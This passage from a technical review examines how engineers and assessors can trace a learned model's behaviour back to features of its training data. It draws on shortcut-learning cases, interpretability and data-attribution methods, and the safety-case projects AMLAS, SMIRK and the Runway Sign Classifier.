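The second classifier, a neural network, also scored very well on the usual test. Removing the tag barely affected it. Both models had learned from the same tagged photographs, though the network had first trained on other images. Even a complete list of the photographs could not have shown which model relied on the tag.

These cases are the best evidence that an assessor needs to link features of the data to outputs. Both models did well on new test images because those images came from the same sources as the training images and contained the same shortcut. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from 2026, lists similar failures in computer vision, medical imaging, language models and networked sensors. The list shows that shortcuts occur in more than one kind of model, but not how common they are.

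### Counting the night images

Checking whether a feature appears in the data is the easiest test, but passing it shows little. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured coverage for a network that marks railway track in camera images. They listed the relevant labels, such as road, fence and traffic light, and found that 712 of the 714 possible pairs appeared together in at least one image.

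However, the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, and did not include fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the overlap between the predicted and actual areas fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Real fog might have a larger or smaller effect, but the near-perfect coverage score did not reflect this weakness. Sahu and Carlan also note that one image is enough for a combination to count as covered.

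Even a few dozen images establish surprisingly little. Suppose the engineers test the pedestrian detector on 40 night images with one pedestrian each, and it finds all 40. If its true miss rate at night is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{40}$. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{40}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/40}\approx 0.072$$

A detector that misses 7.2% of pedestrians at night would therefore still get a perfect score on one such test in 20. The 7.2% is a one-sided upper limit, and the two-sided interval that Zech and colleagues use for their proportions would extend to 8.8%. With one miss among the 40, the one-sided limit would rise to 11.3%.

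| Night images tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, so 40 frames from one evening's drive would be weaker evidence. It also treats night as a single condition, but the engineers divided night into 30 cells by distance, weather and occlusion, and 40 images leave most cells with one image or none. To show a miss rate below 1% in every cell, they would need 299 images per cell, or 8,970 in all, with no misses.

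A trace from the requirement to those 40 images would be correct, but it would show only that night data exist, not that there are enough of them. A trace to the night images in the training set would have the same limitation, but no formula gives the number needed there, so the engineers would have to find it by experiment.

### Finding the slices where a model fails

If a slice is large enough, its error rate can expose a shortcut. The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from NIH. Within one hospital, knowing the hospital doesn't help separate sick patients from healthy ones, so much of the network's apparent skill disappears. The pedestrian detector's engineers could compare lit and unlit roads in the same way if somebody had labelled the lighting.

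Often nobody has. Networks that look for collapsed lungs, for example, have learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. The dangerous errors are on patients without a drain, and hospital records may not include that detail. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, try to find such slices automatically:

1. A separate model converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It does the same for text, and places images near phrases that describe them.
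2. A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction. The images in a group therefore look alike, and the model makes the same kind of error on them.
3. The program compares each group's average embedding with thousands of phrases and picks the closest one as a description.

The Domino paper tested its method in 1,235 constructed settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known slice of the data on which the model did badly. Some slices were rare in the training data, and the paper's example is photos taken at night. On others, the model did badly because of a misleading correlation or wrong labels. The settings included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and some used simulated errors instead of those of a trained model.

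Domino correctly identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% of the rare slices and 41% of the correlation slices.

This is useful for debugging, but an assessor can't conclude much when it finds no weak slices. Domino missed almost two thirds of the weak slices in a test where there was always one to find. Its clustering did worse on photographs than simply sorting the images by type of error when the slices were caused by a correlation, which is how a shortcut would show up. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security. These figures date from 2022, and Domino may well do better with newer embedding models.

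### Looking for concepts inside the network

Error rates show where a detector fails, but not what it represents. In 2017, Cheng and colleagues proposed that engineers associate neurons with features. In the same year, *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, presented a systematic way to do this. The method uses images in which people have outlined objects, materials and other concepts. For each unit in the network, it marks the areas of each image where the unit is most active, then measures how well those areas match the outlines of each concept.

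Suppose a unit in the pedestrian detector is active on 100 pixels, street lamps cover 80, and the two areas share 60. Together they cover 120 pixels, so the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. If the overlap were this high across many images, the engineers could call the unit a lamp detector. They would know the network represents lamps, but not whether lamps affect its decisions. They might also overlook a concept that the network represents with many units together.

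Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, address both problems with a method called TCAV. To test the pedestrian detector for reliance on street lamps, the engineers would do the following:

1. Collect pictures that contain street lamps, and a set of random pictures for comparison. A few dozen can be enough, and they don't have to come from the training data.
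2. Run both sets through the detector and record the activity in one layer.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets by that activity. The direction $v$ at right angles to its boundary stands for "street lamp".
4. For each test image $x$ with a pedestrian, calculate how the detector's confidence $h$ would respond to a small push in that direction.
5. Report the share of images in which the push raises the confidence.
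6. Repeat the process with many different random sets, typically 500, and discard the concept unless the score differs consistently from 0.5. Without this check, even a meaningless set of pictures would produce a direction and a score.

The quantity in the fourth step is

$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activity. The third step tests whether the network represents lamps, and the fourth whether its output is sensitive to them. The score ignores the size of the effect, so a score of 0.9 could reflect a strong influence or a tiny but consistent one.

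Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. They trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how reliable the captions were. Each network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it must have been using the object.

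For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the object as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores matched both results.

They also showed heatmaps from these networks to 50 people and asked how important the object and the caption had been. People got the order right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is a problem for anyone who plans to give assessors heatmaps as an explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues did find the source tag with heatmaps, but of another type. Noticing a bright spot in an odd place is probably easier than judging which of two highlighted things mattered more.

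Lamps and darkness tend to appear together, so the direction for "street lamp" might stand for "night" instead. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing related concepts directly. The engineers could collect night scenes with and without lamps, and train the linear classifier to separate the two. Even then, TCAV would link the concept to the output without showing which training images caused the detector to respond to lamps.

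### Retraining on altered data

Zech and colleagues made that connection for the pneumonia network by changing the training data and retraining. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. About 5% of every group had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the two systems. They trained a network on each group and tested it on new patients from the same systems, then on patients from Indiana.

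| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on data from the hospitals it was trained on, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. Since the size of the groups and the overall rate of pneumonia stayed the same, the network most likely exploited the difference between hospitals. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap in performance between the training hospitals and Indiana is clearer, and was statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

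Retraining a model on altered data gives the most direct evidence available for a link between a data feature and an output. Suppose that 30,000 of the pedestrian detector's 100,000 training images show night. The engineers could train several detectors without those images and compare their night-time miss rates with the original's. A detector trained on 70,000 images might be worse simply because it had less data, so they would also need a control group of detectors trained without 30,000 randomly chosen images. To test for the lamp shortcut, they could keep all the night images but edit out the lamps, train a detector on the edited set, and compare it with the original on unlit roads.

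Testing each of the 90 cells with five random seeds would take 450 training runs, plus the controls. Influence functions might reduce the number of runs needed, because the estimated effect of removing a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. But these estimates assume a small change to the data, so they may be inaccurate when a whole slice is removed.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested influence-function estimates using logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value, some came from clusters of similar examples, and others were random. They then removed each group, retrained the model and compared the result with the estimate.

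The estimates ranked the groups well, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimated effects were often the wrong size, usually too small. The earlier example of fitting a line shows why. If the point (3, 6) appears twice, removing both copies changes the slope by −0.78, but the two influence estimates add up to only −0.17. Each estimate assumes that the rest of the data, including the other copy, will still constrain the line.

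Estimates for a slice such as "night" would probably be too small for the same reason. The ranking isn't guaranteed to be correct either. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the estimates and the real effects were poorly correlated or had opposite signs. They don't know why the estimates match the real effects so much better on real data.

They also looked at natural groups, such as the sentences each crowdworker wrote for a language dataset. The correlation was still 0.77 to 0.86. The number of sentences a worker wrote did not predict the influence of that worker's contribution, which is another reason not to infer a slice's influence from its size.

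Koh and colleagues did not establish whether any of this holds for neural networks. The LDS results described earlier don't answer the question, because those experiments mostly removed random subsets, whereas the images in a night slice resemble each other. For now, the pedestrian detector's engineers could use influence estimates to decide which slices to retrain without, but they should not report the estimates as the effects of removing those slices.

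### Comparing two ways of training

The same data can teach different models different things, as the two horse classifiers show. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, look for such differences without first guessing what they might be. They compare two training procedures that use the same dataset:

1. For every test image, they estimate how much each training image affects the output under each procedure. They use datamodels for this.
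2. They subtract from the first procedure's list of effects whatever it has in common with the second's. What remains shows which training images matter only under the first procedure.
3. They look for patterns in these remainders that recur across many test images, and check that each pattern matters much more to the first procedure than to the second.
4. They pull out the test images that fit a pattern best. A person looks at them and guesses what feature they share.
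5. They add that feature to other images and measure how the outputs change under both procedures.

In one experiment, both procedures trained networks on the same pictures of animals, but one also used randomly cropped and flipped copies. This standard technique, called data augmentation, raised average accuracy from 81% to 89%. ModelDiff picked out a group of pictures showing spiders on webs. When Shah and colleagues added a web to random images, the augmented networks' confidence in "spider" rose by 15% on average, compared with 1% for the other networks.

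The more accurate networks therefore had the stronger shortcut. The version history that Aravantinos and Diehl propose would show the change to augmentation only as an improvement. The dataset was identical in both cases, so the result also supports their decision to include the learning configuration in the trace.

In another experiment, networks learned to tell land birds from water birds. Adding a yellow patch raised the confidence in "land bird" by 12% for networks trained from scratch, and lowered it by 4% for networks that had first trained on a large general collection of photographs. A human face in the background lowered the confidence by 1% for networks trained from scratch, and raised it by 4% for those with the general training. General training can evidently remove one shortcut and introduce another.

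ModelDiff comes closer than the other methods to a complete chain from training data to output, since it starts from training images, finds a feature and tests the feature's effect on the output. However, its last step changes the test images rather than the training data. It also depends on a person to recognise the feature. And because it subtracts what the two procedures share, it can't reveal a shortcut that both learned. If every version of the pedestrian detector relied on street lamps, the comparison would not reveal that reliance.

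### What each method would have caught

In the table below, only the hospital results for error rates and retraining come from tests. The other entries are judgements about what would probably have happened.

| Method | Hospital shortcut | Source tag on horses |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage record | Shows the hospital of each image, but not whether the network used it | No, because nobody had recorded the tags |
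| Coverage count | No, since both hospitals supplied plenty of images | No |
| Attribution to single images | Perhaps, if someone compared the hospitals of the top-ranked images | Perhaps, if someone noticed the tags on them |
| Error rate by slice | Yes, with each hospital as a slice | Only after someone had labelled the tags |
| TCAV | Partly, for a visible clue such as the metal token | In principle, once someone suspected the tag |
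| Retraining on altered data | Yes | Yes, once someone suspected the tag |
| ModelDiff | Not if both procedures led to the same shortcut | Probably, by comparing the two classifiers |

Lineage seems more useful here than it did in earlier sections. Researchers needed a record of where each X-ray came from to calculate the separate error rates and build the five groups of patients, though that record can't show that a network relies on the hospital.

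Many of the methods work only after someone suspects the right feature. The tag in PASCAL VOC went unnoticed for years, even though the dataset was public and many researchers used it.

### Features that nobody labelled

Critics can therefore object that feature-level tracing misses the dangerous features because it covers only those people have already thought of. The objection has several partial answers.

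Software can propose the features, as Domino, ModelDiff and SpRAy do. SpRAy, developed by Lapuschkin and colleagues, produces a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps. For the horse pictures, it found that the model used four strategies: relying on a horse and rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, or hurdles and other riding equipment.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that had ignored the horse tag. To recognise aeroplanes, the network was using the padding that software had added around the photographs to make them square. In the aeroplane photographs, this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the shortcut.

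Grouping heatmaps works best when the shortcut is in a specific part of the image. The hospital shortcut was often spread across the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough for a network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The differences may come from how the hospitals process or compress their images, and a heatmap that highlights almost the whole image gives a person little to recognise.

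Another answer is to test on data from somewhere else. Testing on the X-rays from Indiana showed that something was wrong without anyone having to identify the feature first. The pedestrian detector's engineers could do the same with footage from a country whose street lamps look different. This method fails if the shortcut exists everywhere. As Zech and colleagues point out, hospitals worldwide treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a network that detects the drains could do well in every external test and still miss untreated patients.

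Newer work uses sparse autoencoders to propose features, so researchers don't have to choose them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activity, or an embedding, as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People or another model then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from scores for its own answers. The paper first estimates which answers had a positive or negative influence on training. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of those answers to find which features of style and content are typical of each group.

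An autoencoder might help identify features shared by the images that most influenced a detector's failure to spot a pedestrian, even if nobody had labelled those features. But it would not establish which of them had affected the detector. The features might also change from one autoencoder to the next. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. An assessor could hardly accept a trace to a feature that disappears when someone repeats the analysis.

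### Features that the model represents but doesn't use

The other main objection is that finding a concept inside a network doesn't show that the concept affects the output. TCAV's sensitivity test partly answers this, but it measures only the response to a very small change. Changing the feature itself and observing the result answers it better, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the tag onto the Ferrari image.

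*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why observation alone may not be enough. Suppose the pedestrian detector has one internal feature for night, $a$, and one for lamps, $b$, and the two are equal in every image that the engineers have. Then three quite different rules produce the same outputs on all of those images:

- confidence $=a$, so lamps have no effect
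- confidence $=b$, so only lamps matter
- confidence $=5a-4b$, so lamps make the detector less confident.

The paper proves more generally that if an intervention would push the model's activity in a direction in which the observed activity never varies, the observations are consistent with any effect. The problem is worst for small slices of the data. For example, the activity recorded from 40 night images can vary in at most 39 independent directions, while a layer of the detector might have hundreds.

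The engineers have the network, so they don't need to infer the rule from recordings. They can switch off the lamp feature and see whether the detector still finds the pedestrian. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a similar test for sparse-autoencoder features. Attribution scores are accurate only for small changes, so it recommends using the highest scores to shortlist features, then checking those features by switching them off or copying their activity from one input to another.

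*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tries to join this half of the chain to the training data. It works with features from a sparse autoencoder trained on a dataset about safety, which contains harmful and harmless prompts. The method has three parts:

1. Select 75 features and fit a simple linear formula that predicts the model's behaviour from them. Each coefficient in the formula represents how much a feature counts.
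2. For a given training example, use influence functions to estimate how the model's weights would change.
3. Calculate how that change would alter the coefficients, both by changing the features' activity and by changing the behaviour that the formula predicts.

The result links a training example to a named feature, and that feature to the output. For the pedestrian detector, this could in principle support a statement such as "these 200 images made the detector rely more on street lamps", which is very close to what an assessor wants.

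Each step is an estimate, though, and the errors can build up. The influence functions may be inaccurate for a large network, and the linear formula simplifies the model. A language model names each feature based on six prompts, and it marks some of its labels as weak. To check the statement about the 200 images, the engineers would still have to remove those images, retrain the detector and test it on an unlit road.

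## Trial projects that built a component to a safety standard

The experiments in the last two sections each tested one link. Other researchers have taken a learned component through a whole safety process, from hazard to test report, and kept the traces. Their components are demonstrators, but they published enough of the documentation for an outsider to follow a trace and see where it stops.

### AMLAS

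The University of York developed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for producing a safety case for a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into 17 activities in six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version with a worked example. The method is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before deployment. It starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, which come from a separate hazard analysis.

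| Stage | Main artifacts it uses | Main artifacts it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | ML safety requirements, with results of validating them |
| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements and a report justifying them; development, internal test and verification datasets; a log of how the team made the data; validation results |
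| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements, development data, internal test data | The model, a development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | ML safety requirements, the model, verification data | Verification results and a log |
| 6. Deployment | System safety requirements, the model, operational scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

The rest of the 34 artifacts are templates for parts of the safety argument, one for each stage, and the team's completed versions of them.

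The templates are diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. Each one starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and ends in evidence, with the context and assumptions alongside. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. An assessor who doubts a claim can follow the lines down to a document or a test result. Unlike the tag on the speed warning, the argument includes a reason for each link.

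In the worked example, a car has to recognise stop signs. The engineers require the detector to find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, based on the car's braking distance and how many frames the camera takes. They also limit false detections to 1% of frames and errors in position to 1.2 metres. They turn these three requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a measure that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The detector has to keep that score in rain, fog, glare and different levels of light, and when the sign is damaged or partly hidden.

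The data must include every viable combination of these conditions. Multiplying the levels that Paterson and colleagues list gives 1,728 combinations, though some may not be viable. In the example, the team finds that too few images show heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

The safety argument links the data to the model's behaviour through a rather weak claim, that the data requirements are sufficient to make it *possible* to develop a model that meets the ML safety requirements. The evidence for this claim is the justification report, perhaps supported by expert review and statistics. Tests in the next two stages establish whether the finished model meets its requirements. An assessor would therefore learn how well the detector works in heavy rain, but not whether the synthetic images had helped. The team could compare models trained with and without the images and record the result in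 the development log, but the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

In Stage 5, the engineers can also measure how a feature of the input affects the finished model's output. They add artificial fog to the test images and find the density at which the score drops below 0.90. For each test image, they may also be able to prove that any fog below a certain density leaves the classification unchanged, although Paterson and colleagues note that such proofs don't yet scale to many of the networks used in industry. Neither method involves the training data.

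### SMIRK, from hazard to test result

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The system closely resembles the pedestrian detector in the earlier sections. A radar detects an object ahead, a neural network classifies whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects images that differ too much from the training data. If the object passes these checks and a final check for physical plausibility, the car brakes.

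SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator. Its ODD is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. This excludes night driving, so SMIRK doesn't have to meet the night-time requirement that has caused so much trouble for the pedestrian detector. The researchers chose this ODD, which they call minimalistic, so that they could complete a safety case. They published the code, the safety case and 185 GB of data.

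One chain of traces runs as follows:

1. **Hazard.** In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake when there is none. This chain follows the first.
2. **System requirement.** SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. **ML requirement.** The network must recognise pedestrians whenever the radar calculates less than four seconds to a collision. A more detailed requirement limits missed pedestrians to 7% within 50 metres.
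4. **Data requirement.** The images must represent all types of pedestrian in the ODD. A matrix shows which data requirements serve which ML requirement, and this is the only one it links to the 7% limit.
5. **Dataset.** The simulator offers eight human figures: three women, three men, a boy and a male construction worker. The team recorded each of them in 616 scenarios, varying their speed, direction and distance, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.
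6. **Model.** The network is YOLOv5s, a standard object detector with about 7.5 million parameters, which the team trained from scratch.
7. **Test result.** On 208,884 verification images, the network missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres. With the anomaly detector switched on, the figure was 3.2%.

Every step has an identifier, and a reader can follow the chain in both directions. But the chain doesn't show what the network learned from the data. The team split the images by figure, so that no figure appeared in more than one dataset. The development data contain two men and one woman, in casual or office clothes. The internal test data contain another woman and another man. The verification data contain a third woman, a boy and a construction worker.

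This makes the verification harder and more informative, because the network can't succeed by memorizing a figure. It also means that the development data contains no children, so the network was never trained on one. The collection as a whole meets the requirement to include all types of pedestrian. The team also checked balance across the whole collection, comparing its 12.5% share of children with Swedish population and accident statistics.

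The network still found 99.4% of the children within 80 metres, so it must have generalised from the adults. An assessor who followed the traces from "all types of pedestrian" to the dataset and on to this result might wrongly conclude that the network recognises children because of the images of children.

### What passed and what failed

Borg and colleagues set limits in advance and compared them with the verification results:

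| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone therefore exceeded the limit on false detections. It had also exceeded the limit on the 139,526 internal test images, with a rate of 0.42%, mostly because it mistook cones and spheres for people. The anomaly detector rejected all of these shapes and brought the rate well below the limit.

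The first row understates how well the network detected pedestrians, because the denominator includes images without a pedestrian. A network that found every pedestrian in the verification data would have scored 96.3%.

In the last row, the identifier links the requirement to its test, but the two use different limits. Under the requirement as written, 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss in five frames, so 1% may fail. The test allowed 3% to fail. The complete component, at 2.3%, passes the test but fails the requirement. One of the two limits may be a mistake. A tool that checks only whether each requirement has a linked test would miss the mismatch, so someone has to read both the requirement and the test to find it.

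The network was weakest on pedestrians at the edge of the frame, who are only partly in view. It found 84.0% of them on its own and 78.1% with the anomaly detector. On its own it missed 165, the same number of pedestrians as it missed within 50 metres, so these are probably the same images. The team's list of slices links this group to the data requirement on camera angles, although a different requirement covers partly hidden pedestrians.

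### The construction worker

The anomaly detector fixed the false detections at a price. Over the whole verification set, it raised the number of missed pedestrians by 2,762, from 4,255 to 7,017. The results by slice show whom it rejected:

| Group in the verification data | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the anomaly detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
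| Men | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

The construction worker is the only man in the verification data. All the additional misses happened within 50 metres, and each figure appears in roughly 30,700 images at that range. The component therefore missed the worker in about 8.4% of those images, above the 7% limit that it met on average.

Borg and colleagues report a pass, which is correct because their limit, as written, applies to all pedestrians together. They identify children as the hardest group and show separately that the limits hold for children within the required distances, but they give no such calculation for the worker. They also require the component to recognise pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, but set no numerical target for this.

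A likely explanation is that the anomaly detector's training data contained no work clothes. If so, a gap in the training data led to this output, which is dangerous because road workers work near traffic. But the woman in the verification data was also new to the detector, which hardly ever rejected her, so an unfamiliar figure alone doesn't cause the problem. The team could test the explanation by adding images of the worker to the training data, retraining the detector and testing it on a different figure in work clothes.

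The rate per image could understate the effect in operation. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so a single bad frame could prevent it from braking. The worker appears in four of the 25 system-test scenarios with pedestrians. The car braked in all four, but four scenarios are too few to rule out a failure of this size.

### Cylinders and collisions

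During development, the SMIRK team found that the network could not tell pedestrians from simple shapes unless the training data included some frames with a cylinder. These frames make up only 0.23% of the development data. The paper lists the finding among its lessons learned but gives no figures, so a reader can't judge the size of the effect. This is the only trace in the project that links a feature of the training data to an output by experiment. All the others rely on documents or on tests of the finished component.

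The data requirement behind the cylinders, which is to include both positive and negative examples, is missing from the traceability matrix. The matrix has columns for only 19 of the 20 data requirements listed in the text. The team says it added this requirement mainly to match earlier work and to answer questions assessors might ask. An assessor who relied on the matrix would miss the data feature with the best experimental support.

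For the system tests, the team picked 25 scenarios with pedestrians out of 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once, and added 13 scenarios with simple shapes. The team then ran them all again with small random changes. The car never braked for a shape, and in the 25 original scenarios with pedestrians it started to brake at the first possible moment.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two of these cases. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed before impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. Neither counts as a failure because the test checks only whether the car starts to brake. This follows from the system requirement, which mentions braking but not avoiding a collision.

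### The Runway Sign Classifier at level D

The other well-documented project comes from aviation. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a hypothetical system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. They wanted to test their proposal, described earlier, that a trained network can replace the low-level requirements in DO-178C.

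They consider three versions with the same kind of network. The first reads the signs out to the pilot, who can see them anyway, so it needs only level D. The second can warn the pilot or brake if the aircraft is about to pass a no-entry sign, and they put it at level C. The third, which guides an aircraft that taxis by itself, would be level B or A.

For the first version, the system must recognise signs less than 75 metres away with a precision of at least 95%, figures the researchers chose arbitrarily. They then wrote more specific requirements for the network, for example that it must recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high in a 128 by 128 pixel image. This is ordinary refinement, and anyone can check the network requirements against the system requirements.

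The researchers generated about 1,000 images with a flight simulator and selected 500, using 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from videos filmed in real cockpits. They started with 100 synthetic images and added more until the network reached the desired precision on the test set. This measures how the amount of data affects the result, much like the curves that the National Academies recommend. But it doesn't separate the effects of different data features, and the network's final score is less convincing because the researchers used the test set to decide when to stop adding images.

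The traceability objectives caused little difficulty at level D, which doesn't require the links that a network lacks. Dmitriev and colleagues had argued in their proposal that the link from high-level requirements to system requirements is implicitly satisfied, because one set of written requirements serves as both. Ordinary tests connect those requirements with the finished program.

### What changed at level C

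Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, built the second version and examined 23 further objectives that apply at level C, from DO-178C and its supplement on model-based development. They left out source code, planning and some other areas that they considered no different for machine learning. By their count, they dealt with the 23 objectives in three ways:

- **They met 14 directly.** For instance, colleagues reviewed the written requirements to check that they were verifiable. Tests of the trained networks served as evidence that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones.
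- **They covered four by testing the networks on their own.** These objectives concern the finished program, and the team didn't build one for the aircraft's hardware.
- **They justified five through the system's architecture.** These include the objective that low-level requirements must be traceable to high-level requirements.

The table behind this count gives an architectural justification for only four objectives. The most likely fifth is the objective on coupling between parts of the software. According to the table, traditional methods would work for that objective, but the team hadn't applied them. The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument, but an independent assessor would probably have asked about it.

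The level C project treats the datasets as high-level requirements and the trained networks as low-level requirements, so the missing trace between the two is the trace from the training data to the network. The team describes both producing this trace and identifying derived requirements, meaning any network behaviour that nobody asked for, as practically infeasible. It also found no meaningful way to measure how well the tests cover the network.

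The researchers tried to reduce the need for the link instead of making it. They used two networks with different architectures. One person trained the first in MATLAB on images from one flight simulator, and another trained the second in Python on images from another simulator. A safety monitor, written as ordinary software, compares the networks' results and marks the output as invalid if the sign types differ or if the boxes overlap by less than 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team argues that each network then needs only level D, although the whole system is at level C.

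This protects the aircraft as long as the two networks make different mistakes. Using different data and people makes that more likely, but both datasets followed the same written requirements. If signs in both simulators always stood on short grass, for example, both networks could learn to rely on the grass. They would then make the same mistake, and the monitor would not detect it.

The team chose the 0.32 threshold to keep the output available more than 95% of the time. The paper does not give the number of wrong answers that the monitor caught or missed, which would be the most useful figure for an assessor who has to accept the monitor in place of a trace.

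### Tags on the images

The level C project did restore traces between the written data requirements and the images. The requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance, camera height and sideways offset. The researchers tagged each file while preparing the data, and a tool called DataTrace linked the tags to the requirements and counted the images for each requirement. In one dataset of 552 images, 228 show fair weather, 108 rain, 96 fog and 48 snow. A reviewer can open the snow images from the matrix and check that they show snow.

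The counts for the times of day add up to 552, the total number of images. The counts for the four kinds of weather add up to only 480, so at least 72 images trace to no weather requirement. The paper doesn't discuss either sum.

There are larger gaps between the data requirements and the system requirements. The system has to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, and Dmitriev and colleagues write that they carried the original requirements over unchanged, but the data requirements cover only distances from 10 to 16 metres. Conversely, no system requirement explains the images of fog and snow, because the system has to work only in normal light and clear visibility. Since the numbers were arbitrary, this may not matter for a demonstration. Still, the gaps show why two-way traces are useful, because a reviewer can find both without understanding the networks.

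All of these traces are documents. The paper lists 48 snow images but doesn't report accuracy by tag, so readers can't tell whether the networks read signs in snow. The team also didn't retrain the networks without the snow images. Even if all 48 had been test images and a network had made no mistakes on them, its error rate in snow could plausibly have been as high as 6%.

The 2023 paper leaves the autonomous version, at level A or B, for future work. The obstacles are the same ones the architecture had to compensate for at level C. Nobody can trace the networks to their training data, list their unrequested behaviour or measure how much of it the tests have exercised. The team's argument for using two networks and a monitor covers only level C. The team plans to study the statistical quality of the data, the stability of the networks and ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs. These studies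 could provide better evidence about the finished system without making it possible to trace the networks to their data.

The runway detector of Durand and colleagues is also at level C. They derived that level and the permitted failure rate from the same hazard analysis, which gives their numbers a justification that the runway-sign numbers lack. They ran their training software in a deterministic mode, which should make a run easier to reproduce. But they started from a network pretrained on other images, so a full trace would have to include that earlier training. Their simulations measure how landing conditions affect the finished network, but the link from the training data to that network again rests on documents and reasoning.

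### Who checked the work

SMIRK had the more independent checks of the two main projects. One company led the work on the network, engineers from another tested it, and the two groups kept the verification data separate from development. Reviewers from all the partner organisations inspected the requirements and data specifications line by line. But all of these people belonged to the project, and the paper's first three authors decided among themselves that two of the final tests had passed. The journal's peer review is the only outside check on the safety case that the paper mentions.

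For the Runway Sign Classifier, the researchers proposed the method, built the system and judged whether it complied. Neither team reports approval by an authority. The SMIRK team warns against ever using its system in a real vehicle.

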